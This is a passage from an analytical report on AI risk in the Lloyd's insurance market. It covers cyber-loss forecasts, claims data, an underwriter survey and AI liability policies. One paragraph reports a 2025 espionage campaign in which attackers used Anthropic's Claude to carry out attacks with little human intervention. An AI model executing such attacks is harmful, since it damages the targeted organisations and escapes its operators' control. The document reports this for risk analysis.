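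AI also makes it easier to choose and deceive victims. Criminals can use it to collect information about a company, write to staff in the staff's own language and imitate an executive's voice or face. The analysts expected this to make attacks broader and more frequent, with more severe losses. They were less sure that AI would help criminals hide their identity or launder money, so they rated the evidence for that as low.

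The fourth driver is the most closely related to accumulation risk. The analysts saw a few suppliers, such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, becoming a new tier of cloud provider. If one failed, or an attacker altered its model unnoticed, customers in many industries could suffer losses at the same time. Models trained on the same data might also share the same flaws. For example, insurers who used similar models to select risks could all make the same mistake without knowing it.

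An underwriter using the summary table would rank single points of failure third of the four drivers for impact, but one using the detailed text would rank them joint first with vulnerability discovery. The text rating is more consistent with the analysts' warning that large blackouts, data breaches and market failures would become significantly more likely as AI spread. A scenario about the failure of a major AI supplier would have been a natural next step, but the four further scenarios that Futureset published with Cambridge after March 2024 were about a volcano, a war, a pandemic and a solar storm.

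The study ends with promises of more research, events and work with governments. The Corporation also pointed to the Lloyd's Lab, where the start-up Armilla AI had designed a warranty for AI products and a form of AI liability insurance.

### Small losses: the forecast and the claims

The analysts expected smaller cyber losses to become more frequent, severe and varied over the next 12 to 24 months, and then to level off as defences improved. The period of growth would therefore have ended between March 2025 and March 2026, so the forecast can be checked against later evidence. The Corporation repeated the forecast as its main finding in the Lloyd's announcement *Generative AI is reshaping the cyber threat landscape* (2024).

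Insurers' claims data for 2025 support part of it. Coalition, a cyber insurer with more than 100,000 policyholders, found that the share making a claim rose by 3% to 1.54%, but the average loss fell by 19% to $116,000, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). Together, these changes cut the cost of claims per policyholder by about 17%. Frauds that begin in a company's email became 15% more frequent but 28% cheaper on average. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment, were about as frequent as before, and 86% of victims refused to pay. Coalition credited better security and faster responses.

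The insurer Chubb had similar results for its smallest US customers, whose average claim fell from about $215,000 in 2024 to $142,000 in 2025, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. The average for medium-sized firms rose from about $619,000 to $759,000. Large firms went from about 15 claims per 100 policies to 10. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) noted a general rise since 2022 in how often small firms claim, so that trend started before the Corporation made its forecast.

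Crime statistics look worse, with victims reporting losses of $20.9bn to the FBI in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Fraud made up 85% of the total, and much of it probably falls outside cyber insurance. The FBI's report also included a section on AI for the first time. SecureWorld, in *FBI* (2026), reported 22,364 AI-related complaints and $893m of losses, about 4% of all reported losses, and called the sum a minimum. Victims presumably often cannot tell whether a criminal used AI.

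The forecast was therefore roughly right about frequency, although Coalition's claims rose only slightly. It was wrong about the severity of small firms' insured losses in 2025. None of the claims data separates the effect of AI from other causes, and data ending in December 2025 cannot show whether losses levelled off afterwards.

### The "improbable" improvement in AI

The analysts expected only a moderate rise in cyber catastrophes. Most criminals want money without attention from intelligence agencies, so they try to contain their attacks, and a catastrophe usually means they have lost control. Better AI might even help them target their attacks more precisely. States that wanted indiscriminate destruction were an exception, but the analysts could not say whether better weapons would be used more often.

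They thought a sharp increase in catastrophes very unlikely without massive improvements in AI, which they considered "improbable" under the industry's current oversight. This is the study's weakest argument. A few pages earlier, they had described how that oversight broke down. The controls they listed also governed who could use a model and for what purpose, and did little to stop companies from building better models.

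The improvement came within the forecast period. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers had used its model, Claude, to carry out attacks as well as for advice. According to Chubb, the targets included large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Chubb said Anthropic believed it was the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". Chubb also reported malicious software that rewrites itself to avoid detection, and autonomous programs that map a company's network and look for weaknesses.

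No catastrophe on the scale of the Cambridge scenario has followed. In August 2025, a cyber attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production for five weeks and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Chubb calls it the most damaging cyber incident in British history but does not attribute it to AI. The attack cost the UK economy about £1.9bn, roughly 0.1% of the loss in the mildest version of the Cambridge payments scenario.

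The espionage case removes the Corporation's 2024 reason for leaving out autonomous AI, at least as far as qualitative evidence goes. People chose the targets, so the case still partly counts as malicious use, which the analysts did study. Their reasoning about catastrophes relies on human criminals who gain from keeping an attack small, so it applies much less well to an AI system that causes damage on its own. Underwriters still need to know how often such systems would cause insured losses and how large the claims would be, and Chubb's report gives no separate figures for these systems.

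## AI in the market's priorities and policies, 2025 to 2026

The Corporation presented AI mainly as a commercial opportunity in the strategy it published in March 2026. Patrick Tiernan, who had succeeded John Neal as chief executive in 2025, built the strategy on four "drivers", none of which is AI: better underwriting, a cheaper and more flexible marketplace, fuller use of the market's capital structure, and "a Lloyd's to be proud of", which concerns the Corporation's culture and service.

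The headline targets are mostly financial. Lloyd's wants the market's combined ratio to average below 95% over ten years and its return on capital to average above 12%. It wants the extra cost of operating at Lloyd's to be 1%, and the Corporation's own costs to stay below 80% of its income. The combined ratio was well below 95% in the first half of 2026, but the target is a ten-year average. None of these targets measures how well the market understands new risks.

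The Corporation lists five expectations of AI. It expects AI to attract investment, which will create new assets and exposures to insure. It expects underwriters to work faster and with better information, while human judgement stays central. It thinks firms will need good data and governance before they can use AI widely, and that AI should strengthen specialists' decisions without replacing the specialists. It also expects the Lloyd's Lab and the market's insurance products to shape AI. An insurer can influence how a client uses AI, for example by charging more if the client has not tested its system, but only if the client wants the cover.

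Elsewhere in the strategy, the Corporation promises to write its own AI strategy and train its staff in AI. It says little about the dangers of AI, except that it must consider the risks and opportunities "holistically". It does not estimate what AI could cost the market.

### Futureset's uncertain standing

The strategy does not mention Futureset. It lists a Corporation with "a broad and self-defined mandate" among the market's problems, and Tiernan promises to stop work that does not increase return or relevance. As a free research platform, Futureset is an obvious candidate for review under that test. But the Corporation says that bringing people together will remain an important role, and does not name research as something to cut.

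In November 2025 Lloyd's still had a web page for the Cambridge scenarios. By October 2026, Futureset's old web address led to a general page, *The latest insights from Lloyd's*, which does not use the Futureset name. It offers reports on emerging risks and counts "the AI revolution" among the challenges of a generation. The solar storm scenario of March 2025 is the last Futureset study that can be dated with confidence. The Corporation does not appear to have announced that Futureset had closed, so it may have dropped the name and kept some of the work.

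Some research on emerging risks continued. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Risk Next Gen* describes a new project in which the Corporation's strategy team analyses managing agents' own risk and solvency assessments (ORSAs) to find emerging risks that appear across the market. In an ORSA, an insurer sets out the risks to its business and the capital it needs to survive them. The project should show the Corporation what firms already worry about, whereas the Cambridge researchers described events that firms might not have considered.

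### Do boards rank AI second?

The Lloyd's Market Association wrote that "many boards" of managing agents had recently cited AI as second only to geopolitical risk on their risk registers, and attributed this to a 2025 Emerging Risks Report from Lloyd's. The claim has been widely repeated. *Understanding AI Exposures* (2026), from ANZIIF, an insurance institute in Australia and New Zealand, omitted the word "many" and said that boards "across the Lloyd's market" were ranking AI second.

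The Corporation's analysis of ORSAs may be the basis of the ranking, but no public source confirms this. The LMA did not say how many boards it meant, or whether they feared claims from clients' use of AI or problems with AI in their own offices. A risk register normally covers anything that could harm the company, so a board might rank AI highly because staff could leak customer data into a chatbot. The claim is reasonable evidence that a good number of boards are paying attention to AI, but poor evidence about insured losses.

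### What underwriters thought AI could cost

The LMA asked about insured losses directly in a survey it published in January 2026. Its staff wrote 65 scenarios across ten classes of insurance, some invented and some based on events that had happened or might have. From April 2025 the LMA invited members to choose the scenarios they knew about and answer 31 questions on each. It received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters. Many scenarios drew too few responses to analyse, so the LMA reported only the four with the most.

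In the professional indemnity scenario, AI gives a client wrong advice, such as a faulty tax calculation or a legal argument that relies on a nonexistent case. In the cyber scenario, an AI malfunction takes a company's systems offline and interrupts its business. In the accident and health scenario, a passenger is injured in a self-driving car, and in the product recall scenario, AI designs or makes a dangerous product.

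The LMA scored each scenario out of five for viability, meaning whether clients were using AI in a way that could cause the loss, and out of five for magnitude, meaning the size of the loss relative to the policy's limit. It multiplied the two scores to get an overall impact out of 25.

| Scenario | Viability | Magnitude | Overall impact | Share expecting losses up to the full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
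| Professional indemnity | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.72 (moderate) | 58% |
| Cyber | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82 (moderate) | 25% |
| Accident and health | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.19 (low) | 36% |
| Product recall | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57 (minimal) | 50% |

The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA) concluded that underwriters were only modestly concerned, although in 86% of all responses they predicted that clients would use more AI within two to three years. In *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026), David Powell, the LMA's head of technical underwriting, said that underwriters were already seeing "early indicators" of how AI could contribute to claims.

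The samples are very small. The published percentages imply about 19 answers on professional indemnity, 11 on accident and health, eight on cyber and six on product recall, so the 50% who thought a recall could use up the whole limit were three people. The averages also hide disagreement. The LMA wrote that respondents were "clearly not fearing full-limits exposure", yet more than half of the professional indemnity respondents thought a loss could reach the full limit.

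The verbal labels also need care, because the LMA rounded the two kinds of score differently. It rounded viability scores to the nearest label, so 2.60 became "plausible", but it rounded magnitude scores down, so 2.87 became "minor". If it had rounded both to the nearest label, the cyber loss would have been labelled "medium" and the professional indemnity loss "sizeable".

In 82% of responses across all the scenarios, underwriters rated clients' management of AI risk as adequate to some degree. But they also told the LMA that they often did not know whether a client used AI at all, because they collected little information about it. The ratings are therefore better evidence of underwriters' confidence than of clients' safety. On professional indemnity, for example, 89% thought the risk management was adequate, although a third did not know whether clients tested their AI properly.

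The survey also left out accumulation. The LMA asked how much of one policy's limit a loss might use, and told respondents to assume that the policy covered it. If an AI error costs an accountant's insurer £5m, the magnitude score is the same whether one accountant makes the error or 500 do. The LMA did compare AI with junior staff, whose mistakes professional indemnity insurers have always covered, and suggested that the difference might be one of scale. That difference is crucial for accumulation, because 500 firms that each employ their own junior accountants may well all use the same model.

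The association's International Professional Indemnity Committee has separately written guidance on generative AI. According to Actuarial Post, the committee warns that lawyers, accountants and architects who rely on the technology face liability for errors, data breaches and regulatory trouble.

### Insurers' own use of AI

Two other Lloyd's Market Association (LMA) surveys, unlike this one, concern AI inside insurance companies. In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in actuarial and risk* (2025), 30 chief actuaries and chief risk officers answered questions about their firms, and only 25% reported using AI. In the *LMA Survey on AI Risk Management* (2026), most of the 39 respondents reported using it. The second group also included operations managers and risk analysts, so part of the increase may reflect who answered.

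Most uses were modest, such as summarising reports and writing up meetings, although some firms were testing AI for checking policy wordings and sanctions. Among respondents, 72% had a framework for governing AI and 62% required a person to review AI output, but 36% had not fully settled who was accountable for AI. Few worried that insurers would all start to behave alike. The LMA cautioned that this could change if the same suppliers' models came to dominate. The Corporation had also warned about such dominance in its 2024 study of generative AI.

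### From the Lloyd's Lab to a policy

Armilla AI brought a new kind of cover to the market through the Lloyd's Lab. The Canadian company, founded in 2020, tests AI models for errors and other weaknesses. In 2023 it joined the Lab's tenth group of start-ups, where, according to Lloyd's' *Armilla AI*, it designed a product warranty and a liability policy and found more syndicates willing to back it. The Lab also covers subjects other than AI. *15 insurtechs compete in 'record-breaking' Lloyd's Lab* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reported that the ideas pitched by 15 start-ups seeking places in September 2026 included space-weather data and weather intervention.

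Armilla's main partner was Chaucer, an insurance group with syndicates at Lloyd's. The two began with the warranty. A warranty of this kind typically pays the buyer of an AI product if the product fails to perform as the seller promised, whereas liability insurance pays when someone else makes a claim against the policyholder. Chaucer also sponsored Armilla's application to become a coverholder.

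In April 2025 Chaucer (2025) announced the liability policy, for customers in the United States facing claims anywhere in the world. It covers legal costs and damages when an AI system performs worse than it should. The stated causes are hallucinations (false or misleading output), model drift (a decline in performance over time), and other mechanical failures or departures from expected behaviour.

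If a lender's model for checking loan applications becomes less accurate as applicants' circumstances change, borrowers may sue over its mistakes. Nobody can then show that the model drifted unless the insurer knows how accurate it was at the start. This is why Armilla's testing matters, and why the University of Surrey team suggested in 2019 that insurers would have to examine an algorithm before covering it. The policy is less obviously suited to cases where a criminal misuses a model that works well, which was the danger the Corporation studied in 2024.

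In February 2026 Chaucer and Armilla launched a combined product, Vanguard AI. Araullo (2026), in *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*, reported that Chaucer's policy covers cyber attacks, system outages and liability for technology services, with limits of $10m. Armilla's separate policy, which Lloyd's insurers back, covers AI liability with limits of $25m or more per organisation.

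The most useful feature may be the rules that determine which policy covers a loss. If a hacker alters a company's chatbot and it quotes customers the wrong prices, the loss is both a cyber attack and an AI error. Two unrelated insurers could each argue that the other should pay. Rules written in advance should shorten that dispute, although no court has tested them in a reported case.

Araullo gives examples of the kind of loss that might create demand. The tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a claim that its recruitment software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. This is a weak example of AI risk, since a fixed age limit looks more like an ordinary programmed rule than a model's mistake. A case against the software company Workday could be much larger, since it may include millions of job applicants. Workday has said its customers rejected 1.1 billion applications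 using its tools in the period concerned. Whether Armilla's policy would pay for such a case depends on the policy's exact wording.

Neither Chaucer's announcement nor Araullo's report gives the number of policies sold or claims paid. The products show that some underwriters will insure AI risk, but without claims data there is no way to judge whether they price it correctly.

Other firms with Lloyd's operations have added explicit AI cover to policies they already sell. McGee (2026) reports in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* that CFC, a specialist insurer, added such cover to its intellectual property policy in September 2026, after Beazley launched its own AI cover.

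### Low prices and unclear policies

Insurers are taking on these risks while prices are falling. In slides for the last quarter of 2025, Lloyd's (2025) called the market's ambition to grow in cyber "worrying" and said that casualty rates, the prices for liability insurance, were "probably insufficient". Rachel Turk added AI to these concerns in a May 2026 message to the market, in which she described cyber margins as thin and weakening. Wells reported that she warned that criminals' use of AI was making cyber risk more complicated and that AI raised questions about what policies cover. Even without AI, she said, it was not always clear whether underwriters meant a cyber policy to include liability. She saw clearer wording as the one thing within the market's control.

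The comment on casualty prices may matter more for AI than the one on cyber. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* describes silent AI exposure building up in casualty insurance. If liability policies were already underpriced, their premiums left little to cover AI losses as well. An underwriter who adds a charge for AI may lose the client to a competitor who does not.

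### Exclude, insure or wait

Insurers disagree about what to do with silent AI. They could exclude AI losses from ordinary policies, cover them expressly, or leave the policies alone until large claims show what needs to change.

Some policies may in effect already exclude AI losses, because the Lloyd's Market Association (LMA) considers that most of its model cyber clauses apply to AI. In a review updated to November 2025, the LMA rated the potential AI exposure under each clause as "low" if the clause fully excludes cyber risk, "medium" if it restores or affirms limited cover, and "high" if it grants full cover. The ratings are only indicative, since the result of a claim would depend on the facts and the whole policy.

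Broad exclusions are a problem because AI is becoming part of ordinary work. If an accountant drafts most of her advice with AI, a policy that excludes AI errors may no longer cover much of what she does. She and her insurer could also argue for years over whether she or the software made the mistake. Insurance Insider suggests that insurers' approach to silent cyber may not work for AI. Insurers elsewhere in London also worry about the risk to customers. In *How AI is testing insurance cover and claims handling*, Jones (2026), head of the International Underwriting Association, a trade body for London insurers, writes that AI is exposing gaps in existing cover.

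Armilla and Chaucer favour express cover for AI, which they sell. Armilla's technology chief, Baiju Devani, argues that policies increasingly cover AI losses their insurers never meant to cover, or fail to cover ones they did. Chaucer's head of cyber, Piers Tuggey, wants to stop AI losses from distorting policies that were not priced for them. Express cover also makes an insurer's maximum loss easier to calculate. An insurer that sells 100 AI policies with $25m limits can lose at most $2.5bn on them, plus any legal costs that fall outside the limits. If its policies are silent on AI, it may not know which of them could face AI claims. Intelligent Insurer's *AI evolving into standalone insurance class, says Gallagher Re's Newman* reports that a senior reinsurance broker also sees AI becoming a class of its own.

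That cover is hard to price. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance research body, found that generative AI fits poorly with the traditional conditions for an insurable risk because the largest possible losses are excessive, average losses are high, and clients know more about their AI than insurers do. In its survey, businesses that used AI heavily or had already had a serious AI incident were more interested in cover, a pattern insurers call adverse selection. Suppose careful users of AI lose £10,000 a year on average and careless users lose £50,000. If an insurer cannot tell them apart and charges everyone £30,000, the careful firms may decline, and the insurer will lose an average of £20,000 a year on each careless firm that buys. Testing each client's model should reduce the problem, but it costs money.

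Others expect change only after large losses. Swift (2026), in *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class*, reports the view that insurers need to define AI better and that existing products will probably absorb a few large losses first. Neil Kessler, who runs the US insurance intermediary CRC Specialty, thinks businesses recognise the exposure but may need to see real losses before they buy AI insurance, according to Snape (2026), in *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*.

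This is more a prediction than a recommendation. It is plausible, because insurers learned the cost of asbestos the same way. Waiting does little harm if early AI losses are small and separate, since insurers can raise prices as they learn. But if the first large loss comes from a model that thousands of policyholders share, waiting is dangerous, because insurers will already have sold the policies they have to pay out on.

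None of these approaches would transfer the most extreme losses to insurers. The AI company Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock market listing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurance capacity (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Companies list many remote dangers in a prospectus, so the warning does not show how likely such an incident is. But Anthropic had already agreed to a $1.5bn copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover. The settlement was 60 times the $25m limit that Armilla advertised.
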